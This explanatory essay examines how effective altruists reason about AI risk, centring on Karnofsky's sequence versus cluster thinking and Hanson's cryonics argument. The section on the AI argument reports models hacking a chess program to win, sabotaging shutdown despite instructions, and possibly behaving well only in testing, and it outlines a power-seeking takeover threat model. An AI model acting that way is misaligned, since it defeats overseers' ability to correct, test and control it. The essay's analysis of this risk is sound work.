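# Sequence thinking versus cluster thinking in effective altruist reasoning about AI

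## What is the effective altruist case about AI, and why does its form matter?

Effective altruism is a movement and a field of research whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction, says that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They work on causes as different as malaria nets, pandemics, factory farms and the safety of artificial intelligence, but they share a habit of comparing how much good each option does. If one charity helps a hundred times as many people as another for the same sum, an effective altruist gives to that one, wherever those people live and however dull or odd the cause sounds.

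GiveWell does this kind of comparison for charities in poor countries. It estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, though most of the debate about its reasoning happened under the old name. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and began funding AI safety work in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

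Funding for bed nets and funding for AI safety rest on very different evidence. Researchers can give nets to some villages, withhold them from others and count the deaths. Nobody can run a similar trial to test whether a grant makes the end of civilization less likely. When the goal is to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving says it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating, and its staff rely more on qualitative comparison. A funder of AI safety therefore has to decide how far to trust an argument, and a good deal of money depends on that decision.

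### Expected value, and what one huge number does to it

Effective altruists usually compare a sure thing with a gamble by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose a donor has $550,000, which would save about 100 children if spent on bednets. Suppose also that spending it on a campaign for a law against lead paint would have a one-in-ten chance of saving 2,000 lives and would otherwise achieve nothing. The campaign's expected value is 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200 lives. Someone who goes by expected value would fund the campaign, despite the 90% chance that it saves nobody.

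So far, this is the same prudent reasoning that insurers and investors use. But it can also be applied to a research project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive. The project's expected value is 8,000 lives, eighty times that of the nets. Somebody made up the one-in-a-million figure, but even if the chance were ten times smaller, the project's expected value would still be eight times that of the nets.

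The calculation then includes the people who would have lived later. If the disaster would also prevent ten million billion future lives, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth ten billion lives, and the probability hardly matters. Even if it were a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, the project would still be worth a hundred times as much as the nets. A doubter can keep adding discounts for bad data, incompetent staff or wishful thinking, and the product stays enormous. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, complained in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) that one very large number can dominate an entire calculation even after the person calculating has adjusted for expert opinion and track records.

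Numbers of that size entered the discussion largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observed that with very advanced technology, the reachable part of the universe could sustain a vast population living happy lives. Every year of delay in getting there therefore means losing the good lives people could have lived in that year. He nonetheless concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, should care far more about safety, meaning the probability that the expansion eventually happens, than about speed.

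If a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good in each, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its total value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose, so speed matters very little by comparison. Later writers have mostly kept Bostrom's claim about the stakes but dropped his point about delay. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use his phrase typically mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong.

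An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This view depends on more than arithmetic. It also assumes that people who do not yet exist count morally, that a future on this scale is possible, and that something done now can change the odds of it. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions, but they still have the eight billion people alive today to consider.

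### The argument about AI

Stripped down, the argument that AI poses such a risk goes like this:

1. Companies will build very capable AI systems that can pursue goals over long periods.
2. The goals of some of those systems will differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Such systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and they will be able to get it.
4. People will build and deploy them anyway, without enough safeguards.
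5. Humans will then permanently lose control of their future, and may die out.

The fullest recent statement of the case for general readers is *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025) wrote for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. They give reasons at every step. For example, they argue that companies will build goal-directed systems because a machine that can work for weeks without supervision is worth much more than one that needs constant oversight. They say a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it will do, as when we say a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination. This doesn't imply that the system has an inner life.

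An AI system's goals can end up close to what its developers intended but not the same, because developers train the system on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals in line by line. When researchers asked some reasoning models to win at chess, the models hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In another experiment, developers trained a system to finish a simple video game in which a coin had always been along the way. When they moved the coin off the shortest route, the system went after it and sometimes lost.

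In this argument, an AI with odd goals seeks power as a means to achieve them. Money, computing power and not being switched off help with nearly every long-term goal, just as a driver needs fuel whatever the reason for the trip. A capable system with almost any such goal therefore has a reason to seek them, and to get around humans who might interfere. People may deploy such a system because they believe it is safe, perhaps because it behaves well in testing and differently afterwards. Or they may suspect it is unsafe but fear that a rival will deploy one first.

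Zershaaneh Qureshi noted that 80,000 Hours' 2022 article had made a mostly theoretical case, and the 2025 version added experiments. In one, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when explicitly instructed to allow them. 80,000 Hours called the incidents it had collected relatively minor and the support they give "far from definitive". It rated the argument for extreme risk as strong but not decisive. That assessment is fair, because researchers set up the scenarios in these experiments. The results show that the early steps can happen on a small scale, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such a system could take over a world that was trying to stop it.

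The case for acting on the danger also requires that work on the problem can reduce it. Fenwick and Qureshi list this as a separate claim, that the problem is tractable and neglected. In 2022 their organisation counted about 300 people working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. By 2025 it put the number at a few thousand, in the same range as the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity. Tractability is harder to show than neglect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, most respondents rated the problem of aligning AI with human aims as harder than other problems in the field. A donor estimating the value of a donation would multiply the stakes by how much the donation reduces the probability of disaster, which may be a very small fraction of the probability itself.

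Unlike the research project in the example above, the case about AI does not depend on one-in-a-trillion odds. The median researcher in Grace's survey gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 80,000 Hours holds that even 1% would be worth taking very seriously. One per cent of eight billion is 80 million lives, without counting future generations. People who dismiss worry about AI as a trick with big numbers tend to overlook this difference in odds. But this reply to them works only if the 1% deserves trust. There are no past AI takeovers from which to compute it, so the figure comes from people's judgment of the argument, and we still have to ask what kind of argument it is.

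### What kind of argument is it?

Some critics dispute particular steps in the argument. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that future AI systems will be tools under human control. If they are right, the argument fails at its first step. Fenwick and Qureshi answer that companies seem intent on automating human cognitive work, and that goal-directed agents may be the most straightforward way to do it. Both sides can support their positions with evidence about products and incentives. 80,000 Hours also reports that some sceptics think society shouldn't make choices based on unproven arguments of this kind. These sceptics can object without identifying a faulty step.

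The answer depends on what one thinks a good argument justifies. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An argument is reliable to the extent that similar arguments on similar subjects tend to have true conclusions. The blogger Scott Alexander begins *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) with a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument when they dislike it. The friend is logically correct as long as the premises are true and complete. An engineer might reason that ten cables, each able to hold ten tonnes, will hold up a ninety-tonne bridge. The arithmetic is correct, but even if every cable passes its test, the bridge will fall if an anchor gives way. A colleague who checked the reasoning line by line would not find the problem, because no premise mentions anchors.

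Length makes this worse. A conjunctive argument needs every one of its steps to hold, so its probability is the product of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones came true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Five steps at 80% each multiply out to 33%. Karnofsky's example was the economist Robin Hanson, who set out ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics, the freezing of one's body in the hope of later revival. Hanson put each at between 50% and 80%. Ten steps at 80% multiply out to about 11%, and ten at 50% to about one in a thousand, so the range is already wide. Karnofsky worried about a different error, one that no amount of care with the other steps could make up for. If a single step should have been given a probability of one in 100,000, the 11% estimate would drop to roughly one in 750,000. Leaving out a condition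 that improbable would have a similar effect.

A disjunctive argument gets stronger with each route it adds, because any one of them is enough. Parts of the AI case are disjunctive. 80,000 Hours describes three ways AI systems might disempower humanity: a single system becomes vastly more intelligent than people, a huge number of copies of a roughly human-level system coordinate, or many different systems collude. If each route had a 20% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If this were one step in a five-step chain and the other four steps were each 70% likely, the whole chain would be about 12% likely, compared with about 5% if only one route were open.

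Treating the three routes as independent is generous, because all of them require AI systems that seek power and all of them get harder if humans monitor those systems well. The more the routes depend on the same conditions, the further the combined probability falls from 49% towards 20%. So a person who calls the case "a long chain" and a person who calls it "many roads to the same place" are each describing part of it, and their estimates can differ by a factor of two even if they agree on every fact about AI.

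People can also judge AI risk from an inside view or an outside view. An inside view works through the causal details of the case, such as how developers train these systems, what a system with a given goal would do, and who would notice. An outside view sets those details aside and asks what experts think or how similar cases have turned out. Outside views of AI can be alarming or reassuring, though people often assume that the inside view is the alarming one and the outside view the reassuring one. Past predictions of doom have a poor record, so someone who groups AI risk with them will worry little. But *Effective altruism in depth* also takes an outside view when it compares humans beside more capable machines to chimpanzees, who have little control over their own future. Grace's survey is another outside view, as is the 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and other public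 figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Much of the disagreement is about which cases count as similar.

One outside view concerns effective altruism itself. *Effective altruism in depth* acknowledges that people in the movement often end up working on issues that seem counterintuitive, obscure or exaggerated, because neglected problems are almost by definition unconventional. Looking for neglected problems is sensible, but it will turn up both problems that people have wrongly overlooked and problems that they ignore because they lack substance. The two can look the same to someone inside the movement who has a clever argument.

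A careful person may go through the argument about AI, find no faulty step, and still feel that something may be wrong. Effective altruists have debated how much money, or how much of a career, that person should stake on the conclusion. The debate has drawn mainly on three cautions: Alexander's "epistemic learned helplessness" (2013), Karnofsky's distinction between sequence and cluster thinking (2014), and the "train to crazy town" that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described to Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

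## What are sequence thinking and cluster thinking?

In June 2014 GiveWell was trying to compare things that have no common measure, such as bednets, research on risky responses to climate change and campaigns against cruelty on factory farms. It rated its options on several criteria, a little like marks from one to five, and preferred those that did well on most, although an organisation that wants to do as much good as possible per dollar would seem to need a single scale. Some readers thought this was irrational. If one project might do a million times as much good as another, they saw no reason to care that its staff seemed less organised. Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's long post on sequence and cluster thinking to explain why he did care.

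Sequence thinking means making a decision with a single model of the world. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into its key questions, takes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which choice each one supports, and weighing those conclusions, with a limit on how much the uncertain ones can count. A perspective may be an elaborate model or just the observation that similar plans have gone badly.

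Most people use cluster thinking without having a name for it. A baseball fan might expect a team to win because it wins more than half its games, has a starting pitcher with a winning record, and is playing at home, while its opponent loses more than half its games. Karnofsky gave this example to a reader who wondered whether cluster thinking always relies on experts. The fan bases the prediction on four rough facts that all favor the same team, without consulting an expert or having a theory of how the game will unfold.

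Karnofsky did not claim the ideas were original and credited two former GiveWell employees, Jonah Sinick and Nick Beckstead. Sinick had contrasted many weak arguments with one relatively strong one. Beckstead had proposed using common sense as a prior, meaning a starting belief to adjust in response to new arguments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already warned against brittle arguments, and Luke Muehlhauser had described combining the answers of several models and then adjusting the result.

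### One choice made two ways

Suppose a donor must choose between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and one that does basic research to improve the odds that humans eventually colonise space. Karnofsky described how each kind of thinker would choose but left most of the quantities as letters. Invented numbers make the effect easier to see.

Suppose the vaccines save one life per $2,500 on paper. The sequence thinker halves the estimated cost-effectiveness because charities understate costs and overstate evidence, then halves it again because the organisation may not be competent. The adjusted estimate is one life per $10,000.

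The research charity spends $1 million a year. The donor guesses that this raises the odds of space colonisation by one in a billion, and values colonisation as highly as saving ten million billion lives. On paper, then, the charity saves ten million lives a year, or ten per dollar. The donor knows that this is speculative and cuts it severely: by 95% for the shakiness of the calculation, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. Those are the discounts in GiveWell's example, and they multiply to

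0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000125

This leaves only 0.0125% of the original estimate, or one part in 8,000. Since that estimate was ten lives per dollar, the adjusted estimate is still one life per $800, which makes the research charity more than twelve times as cost-effective as the alternative.

The vaccines keep 25% of their estimated value and the research keeps 0.0125%, so the research wins if its initial estimate is more than 2,000 times higher. Nobody knows the value of colonising space to within a factor of 2,000. If a friend argues for one more discount of 95% to the research, the vaccines win. If somebody then points out that the galaxy could hold a hundred times as many people as the donor assumed, the research wins again, so where the money goes depends on who makes the largest guess.

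A cluster thinker looking at the same facts counts the estimate for the vaccines heavily in their favour, because it is very good and unlikely to be badly wrong. The estimate for the research is even better but might be wrong by almost any amount, so it counts a little in favour of the research. The organisation, the experts and the record of similar charities all favour the vaccines, and the donor is fairly confident in each of these signals, so on balance the donor chooses the vaccines.

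| Consideration | Sequence thinker | Cluster thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lives saved per dollar | Starts from this figure for each charity | Counts it strongly for the vaccines and weakly for the research |
| Shakiness of the estimate | Cuts the vaccines by 50% and the research by 95% | Limits how much the research estimate can count |
| Competence of the organisation | Cuts the vaccines by 50% and the research by 75% | Counts it for the vaccines |
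| Expert opinion | Cuts the research by 80% | Counts it for the vaccines |
| Record of similar charities | Cuts the research by 95% | Counts it for the vaccines |
| Choice | Research | Vaccines |

Karnofsky explicitly denied that his distinction is between calculation and gut feeling, though people often read it that way. Both donors calculate expected values and consider everything in the table, but they handle doubts differently. The sequence thinker responds to a doubt by reducing a number in the calculation, and a large enough starting number can outweigh any such reduction. The cluster thinker instead limits how much the whole line of reasoning can affect the decision.

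### Robustness and the cap

Karnofsky used "robustness" to mean, roughly, the odds that his view would stay the same if he had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. He admitted that the definition could be sharper, but he insisted that robustness is different from precision. A donor could value space colonisation at exactly 3.72 million billion lives and abandon the figure after one conversation. The claim that vaccines save children's lives is vague, but almost nothing a donor might learn would change their mind about it.

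Sandboxing is the limit a cluster thinker places on how much a perspective that lacks robustness can influence a decision. Beyond a certain point, a larger claim gets no more weight. In Karnofsky's example, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

A cluster thinker can sandbox the research charity's estimate because they think their guesses are too poor to decide the matter, without believing that space colonisation is unlikely or having any settled view of it. A sequence thinker tends to treat a 50% chance that a coin lands heads and a 50% chance that a charity fails for some unforeseen reason as the same kind of quantity, although the first comes from a process that everyone understands and the second stands in for ignorance. Karnofsky's complaint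 is that nobody can tell the two apart once the second is in the formula.

Karnofsky added the principle of regression to normality, which says that the stranger the action an argument supports, the more robust the argument has to be before anyone acts on it. One way to apply it is to treat "conventional wisdom is correct and what seems normal is good" as one more perspective and weigh it with the rest. A person could be a cluster thinker without accepting this principle, but Karnofsky thought the two usually go together.

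When an expected-value calculation is robust enough, both styles give the same answer, because the calculation outweighs everything else in the cluster too. Engineers routinely rely on calculations this robust. Pure examples of either style are rare. Karnofsky named the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending on global problems by costs and benefits, as an approach unlike GiveWell's. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected in the comments that a panel of economists makes the project's final ranking and often departs from the benefit-cost ratios. Karnofsky replied that few if any examples are entirely pure, and that the ratios still seem central to the project's work.

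### Hanson's ten steps

Karnofsky's example of excellent sequence thinking was Hanson's ten-step argument for cryonics. Hanson imagines that revival would mean scanning the frozen brain and running it as a computer simulation. Jeff Kaufman, who collected estimates of this kind in a spreadsheet titled *Cryonics Probabilties*, copied out the ten steps with Hanson's numbers. Civilisation has to survive and keep improving its technology. The cryonics company and its successors have to keep the body frozen throughout, and somebody has to be willing to pay for the revival. Several steps concern freezing, scanning and computing. At the end, the simulation has to be as worthy of the customer's concern as the customer's own child. Hanson put nine of the steps at 80%, and put the one that requires working models of brain cells at 50%:

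0.8⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.067

So his total was 6.7%. *Plastination versus Cryonics*, an essay comparing two ways to preserve a brain, dates the estimate to 2009, rounds it to about 6%, and lists it beside other people's estimates, which range from 0.2% to over 85%.

Hanson then used the probability to estimate what cryonics is worth in dollars, in a passage that a reader quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Someone who earns $50,000 a year, values a year of life at twice that, and discounts future years at 2% would value a very long life at about $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. Hanson halved this because the customer only half identifies with the simulation. A 5% chance of the remaining $2.5 million is worth $125,000, about what the most expensive cryonics cost at the time. The calculation turns ten guesses about the distant future into a reason to buy cryonics, as sequence thinking is meant to do.

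Another reader on Overcoming Bias accepted all ten steps and was more optimistic than Hanson about four of them, but gave the models of brain cells a 0.1% chance and three other technical steps between 5% and 10% each. These numbers multiply to about one in seven million, which would make the same contract worth 34 cents. The reader described the result as around one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of more than a hundred, and said it "seems about right to me", perhaps because nobody has a feel for numbers this small.

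One step can do even more damage on its own. A 2008 post on the economics blog Econlib had already declared that a copy of a person, however accurate, "just doesn't count" as survival, and put the chance of physical revival below one in a billion. Anyone who agrees has to change Hanson's last 80% to roughly zero, and then the state of brain scanning no longer matters. In Bet On It's *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, the economist Bryan Caplan recalled that when Hanson presented the argument to him, he spent almost all of his time on the scientific fields and their progress. People naturally take the most care over the steps they know best, but the weak step may be a different one.

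Hanson later polled other people on eight similar steps and reported the results in a July 2024 newsletter, which John Clark (2024) forwarded to a mailing list. The median respondent gave a 2.7% chance that cryonics organisations would survive and keep a customer frozen until an advanced civilisation arose. Hanson had put nearly the same step at 80%. The eight medians multiply to 0.099%, which by his earlier method would make the contract worth about $2,500.

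So people calculating the same product in good faith got $125,000, $2,500 or 34 cents. Karnofsky also worried that forgotten conditions and overrated steps mostly make an unusual plan look better than it is, so correcting them usually pushes the decision back towards normal behaviour. That holds for a plan with one path to success, but if Hanson had forgotten a second way to revive people, correcting the mistake would raise his total.

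A cluster thinker would also notice that only about 4,000 people have signed up, and would probably keep the money. That choice is sensible and saves money if Hanson is wrong, but if he is right, the cluster thinker dies because they did what most people do.

### Why cluster thinking might choose better

The cryonics case shows how a sequence can go wrong, but cluster thinkers make mistakes as well. Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect their mistakes to be less bad. He acknowledged that these reasons overlap and may partly be the same argument in different words. Their number may therefore make his case look stronger than it is.

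His first argument was that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics generally combine several models and don't let any one dominate, especially a shaky one that contradicts the rest. He quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver, who drew on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades, Tetlock had asked 284 experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic outcomes, then compared their answers with what happened. The experts he called hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea, did worse than the foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. Tetlock told Silver that foxes often do in their heads what a group of hedgehogs would do together.

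That is good evidence about the sort of question Tetlock asked, but it applies less well to choosing a charity. A forecaster who answers hundreds of questions can miss a few and still score well, since each counts about the same, whereas one missed opportunity might matter more to a donor than all the others together. Karnofsky remarked that if one component of a prediction system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the cause would probably be a coding error. In an election model it certainly would be, but enormous differences between charities can be real. A nuclear war could affect vastly more people than a village clinic can treat.

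The argument from impaired judgment is more original. Imagine a drunk person who reasons, step by step, that jumping from a height has a very high expected value. They could discount the conclusion by 90% to allow for the alcohol, but the alcohol would also affect their choice of discount. Refusing to do anything strange that night works much better, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the reasoning is. Karnofsky thought that a young child should be cautious in the same way, and that almost every adult should be to some degree. People who think they are unusually rational will feel exempt, but he warned that such confidence is easily misplaced, especially when it comes from finding flaws in what other people say rather than from achieving their own goals.

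This seems right about jumping off things. The comparison works because the drunk can safely stay put. Someone facing a new kind of danger may have no safe option, and "do what people normally do" could then be the reckless choice.

Karnofsky also worried about harm done in pursuit of a great end. He thought sequence thinking gone wrong fairly described various violent fanatics, who let one overriding concern justify terrible acts, and he gave Marxist reasoning as an example. His rule was that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends must be, and a larger promised benefit doesn't make the case more robust. This is his most persuasive argument, since the harm in these cases is near and certain while the benefit is distant and speculative. He conceded that this protection is limited. Fanatics also overrate the robustness of their theories, and where ordinary opinion is itself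 monstrous, a pull towards normality encourages people to go along with it.

Karnofsky expected that most effects of a philanthropic action would usually be ones nobody had thought of. A sequence thinker has trouble with such effects, because the method works by listing outcomes and an unknown outcome can't be listed. He believed that cruder guides do better here. Following common-sense morality often seems to bring unexpected good results, and expert opinion often seems to predict which way the arguments one hasn't yet heard will point. He compared this to the stock market, where an amateur with a brilliant theory about a share should assume the theory is worthless, since professionals have already looked. Someone who really does know more than the others in the market can relax that assumption. But few professionals have examined a neglected problem, so there may not be much expert consensus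 to defer to.

Karnofsky expected his last argument to convince the fewest people. In his experience, sequence thinkers settle too early on a best guess and exploit it, when they should still be exploring. The number that dominates their model, such as the value of space colonisation, is often the hardest to learn anything about, so they keep debating it. Cluster thinkers see many close calls that a bit more research could settle. Beckstead added that when two good perspectives disagree, there is usually something to learn about one of them. Karnofsky admitted that he had trouble giving convincing examples. A sequence thinker could also reply that the calculation can include the value of learning more. Karnofsky's claim is about habits, and his evidence was mostly his own impressions of effective altruists.

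### What the cap costs

Within days, Robert Wiblin, who later hosted 80,000 Hours' podcast, pointed out a weakness in this kind of scoring in the GiveWell comments. He asked readers to suppose that people believe the solar system is all there is. A charity that promotes space colonisation scores five out of five for potential impact but still ranks lower overall than a charity that helps people now. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. Space is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, but the ranking doesn't change because the space charity already had the top score for potential impact.

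Wiblin conjectured more broadly that cluster thinking improves the typical result but worsens the average. He thought it fails less often, but tends to fail when the most is at stake, because that is when one consideration really does outweigh all the others. He granted that pure sequence thinkers have the opposite problem and can become fanatics who can't be persuaded that anything besides their one consideration matters. He was more worried about people ignoring scale, even within effective altruism.

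Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He thought an ideal reasoner could rationally react to the astronomers in that way, and he denied that cluster thinking gives up expected value. The drunk's leap is a mistake, not merely a bet that usually fails. He had also published a formal model alongside the post to support this view. Still, the drunk's case doesn't refute Wiblin's. An onlooker can tell that the drunk's estimate has no basis, but the astronomers' discovery is solid, and it would be odd to give no weight to a solid discovery about how much is at stake.

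Beckstead made a similar point with an everyday example in which every perspective but one concerns manners or office rules, and the remaining one is a vague suspicion that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown. A sensible person would give the suspicion more weight than everything else. Karnofsky's reply improved on the original post by explaining that certainty limits how much weight a perspective can have but doesn't alone determine it. An extraordinarily uncertain argument can only matter a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if it concerns something very important, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly. The suspicion about the meltdown can therefore easily outweigh the other perspectives, provided it is reasonable. Much of the dispute then depends on whether a given argument is extraordinarily or only moderately uncertain, and Karnofsky had no procedure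 for telling which.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, doubted that the enormous ratios were real. He thought they often appear because someone explores the largest possible gains for one cause and not for another. In the example above, the donor counted future generations for the space charity but only living children for the vaccines. Children who survive also affect the future, through everything they and their descendants go on to do. If the donor makes the most ambitious plausible case for both, the gap should be far smaller than a factor of ten billion. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gap but doubted that it would narrow it enough, since the donor would also have to guess the effects of bednets on the distant future, and those guesses alone could swing the result. Shulman's check is still worth making, because it doesn't require a cap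 and it catches a mistake that is very easy to make.

### What sequence thinking is for

Karnofsky still thought the world needs more sequence thinking, and needs it more than it needs more cluster thinking. He felt that effective altruists give too little weight to what is normal, but that nearly everyone else gives it far too much. Someone who always follows experts and custom will never discover when they are wrong. Sequence thinking lets people set both aside for a while and see where an argument leads, and he thought many scientific breakthroughs had come about this way.

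He had examples from his own life. He had at first resisted the idea that aid to poor countries does more good than aid within rich ones, the claims made for labour mobility, and long-term-minded effective altruists' views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. Each looked to him like a naive string of logic. He later decided that other people had researched these arguments far more thoroughly than he had realised. A cluster thinker can misjudge how well researched an argument is for years without any number looking wrong. This was not exactly a failure of the cap, since it allows a well-researched argument to carry weight.

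A chain also lets other people see what someone thinks. In Hanson's cryonics polls, for example, respondents put the chance that freezing saves enough information at 8.5%, and the chance that organisations keep the customer frozen for long enough at 2.7%. Yet Hanson complained, in the newsletter that Clark forwarded, that most research goes into improving the freezing. He proposed fixing brains with chemicals instead, so that they could be stored near room temperature without an organisation to look after them. If that lowered the first chance to 5% and raised the second to 50%, the overall chance would rise about elevenfold. These inputs are still doubtful, but splitting the question into steps turned a vague feeling that cryonics won't work into a suggestion about what to fix. Nobody could have got that suggestion from the fact that most people don't sign up for cryonics.

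Karnofsky similarly said that GiveWell's own estimates had probably been more valuable for provoking debate and raising new questions than for showing that one top charity beat another. He added that people who favour sequence thinking had often pushed him to spell out his views, and that he had rarely regretted doing so.

He thought that sequence thinking also leads to deeper understanding, though slowly. People who rely on it tend to ask naive questions when a subject is new to them, while cluster thinkers hold sensible opinions from the start but improve much less. Predicting what will happen in a radically unfamiliar situation requires an account of causes, because patterns from familiar situations may not carry over. This is a serious point in favour of sequence thinking about new technology, where the lack of precedents also weakens cluster thinking.

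Putting everything into one calculation also helps people account for scale, since many feel roughly as moved by a thousand deaths as by a million. Karnofsky did not go as far as the common view that calculation cures bias in general. The largest numbers in such models are usually guesses, and it often seems possible to get whatever answer one likes. Someone who distrusts their gut feeling about which charity to support does not obviously gain anything by relying instead on a gut feeling about the value of colonising space.

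### Exploring with one and deciding with the other

Karnofsky's solution was to use sequence thinking for generating, reflecting on and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. GiveWell would work hard to trace how a charity's activities lead to results and to estimate its cost per life saved, and would then give those findings limited weight in its recommendation. The estimate is an input to cluster thinking, but producing it requires sequence thinking.

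He allowed exceptions for new ideas, which are usually flawed but often contain something important. It can be worth betting on an idea that is probably wrong as it stands, provided the bet helps people test and improve the idea and doesn't crowd out bets on more promising ones. GiveWell was such a bet. Its charity recommendations of 2006 and 2007 rested on over-optimistic figures, and following them did less good than it appeared to, but support for them also helped a young organisation grow and correct its methods.

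This allows some behaviour that looks inconsistent. Karnofsky was happy to promote the philosopher Peter Singer's case for giving generously without giving as much as Singer's argument requires. If the aim is to get an idea tested and developed, a person can achieve much of it while living a fairly ordinary life, though a critic could call that conclusion convenient. The same reasoning supports spreading a large budget over causes whose assumptions contradict one another, but it doesn't settle how much each cause should get.

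### "I see no problem with your reasoning"

Cluster thinkers are frustrating to argue with. Karnofsky knew this because he repeatedly told people that he saw no problem with their reasoning but wasn't placing much weight on it. To someone who has carefully checked every premise, this sounds like a refusal to think.

His advice to that person was to stop defending the premises and make the conclusion more robust. Better evidence for a number helps, even when both sides already accept it as their best guess, but it helps more to find separate arguments that rest on different assumptions and reach the same conclusion. His example was the claim that donations do more good in poor countries. The basic argument is that people there are much poorer and helping them costs less. He took it more seriously after learning that people he respected mostly agreed, that sceptical estimates of the cost of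 saving a life were higher than the advertised ones but still impressively low, and that aid agencies had been behind the eradication of smallpox. These facts make it less likely that the original argument is wrong in some way nobody has noticed, though they don't answer any objection to it.

That advice is useful when the cluster thinker is honest. Karnofsky had noticed that intelligent people, when asked why they believe something, often give a single weak reason. He suspected that some of them were drawing on many impressions they couldn't easily list, and reported one of the weightier ones. Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, liked the point but wrote in the GiveWell comments that people who are rationalising do the same thing. When one reason is refuted, they offer another, whether or not it had anything to do with their original belief. This makes it hard to tell honest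 cluster thinking from rationalisation, in others or in oneself.

Karnofsky answered that it often isn't easy, and that he made mistakes in both directions. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss a person who seems credible on other grounds. Making up his mind about such a person usually took a lot of thought, and in the meantime he gave their view an intermediate amount of weight.

Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. If he had ten arguments for a view and somebody refuted one, he could always say that nine were left. Hardly anyone has the patience to refute several at once, so he could keep the view whatever its merits. His remedy was to re-examine the other nine whenever one was seriously weakened. Karnofsky agreed about the danger, but noted that people can rationalise with sequences too, by adjusting their guesses until they get the answer they want.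 A written chain, he added, at least lets a critic see where they did it.

The exchange leaves cluster thinking with a weakness, because a cluster thinker who is wrong may leave no record of the error. A sequence thinker usually leaves one, as Hanson did when he assigned 80% to the survival of cryonics companies. Karnofsky's method could be easier to check if people wrote down their perspectives, their rough weights and what would change them before the argument began. He had already explained that this is hard for him because many of his outside views come from personal experience that he finds difficult to examine, and even more difficult to share.

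## Can cluster thinking be written down as mathematics?

Karnofsky tried to express cluster thinking mathematically in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), a technical supplement to GiveWell's post. He hoped that technically minded readers would find a formula easier to understand and criticise than a description. He thought the model might well be badly flawed, and several of those readers criticised it at length.

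He began with two bets. One pays him $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays him $100 if a business he knows very little about goes public. His best guess for the business is 60%, which he lowers to 50% to be careful. Each bet is then worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 in expectation, so they are equally good by an ordinary calculation. But nothing he could learn about fair coins would change the value of the coin bet, whereas if he spent an afternoon reading the company's accounts, he might revise the value of the business bet to $5 or $95.

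### A weighted average

Suppose someone judges an action from several perspectives, each of which yields some estimate of the action's value. Karnofsky called these perspectives models, numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and attached three quantities to each:

- eᵢ is the value that model i gives for the action.
- fᵢ is the value it would give if a better informed person corrected it and added whatever it leaves out. Nobody knows fᵢ, but on average it should equal eᵢ.
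- uᵢ is the standard deviation of fᵢ, which measures how far such corrections would typically move the estimate.

If the possible corrected values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the models' errors are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

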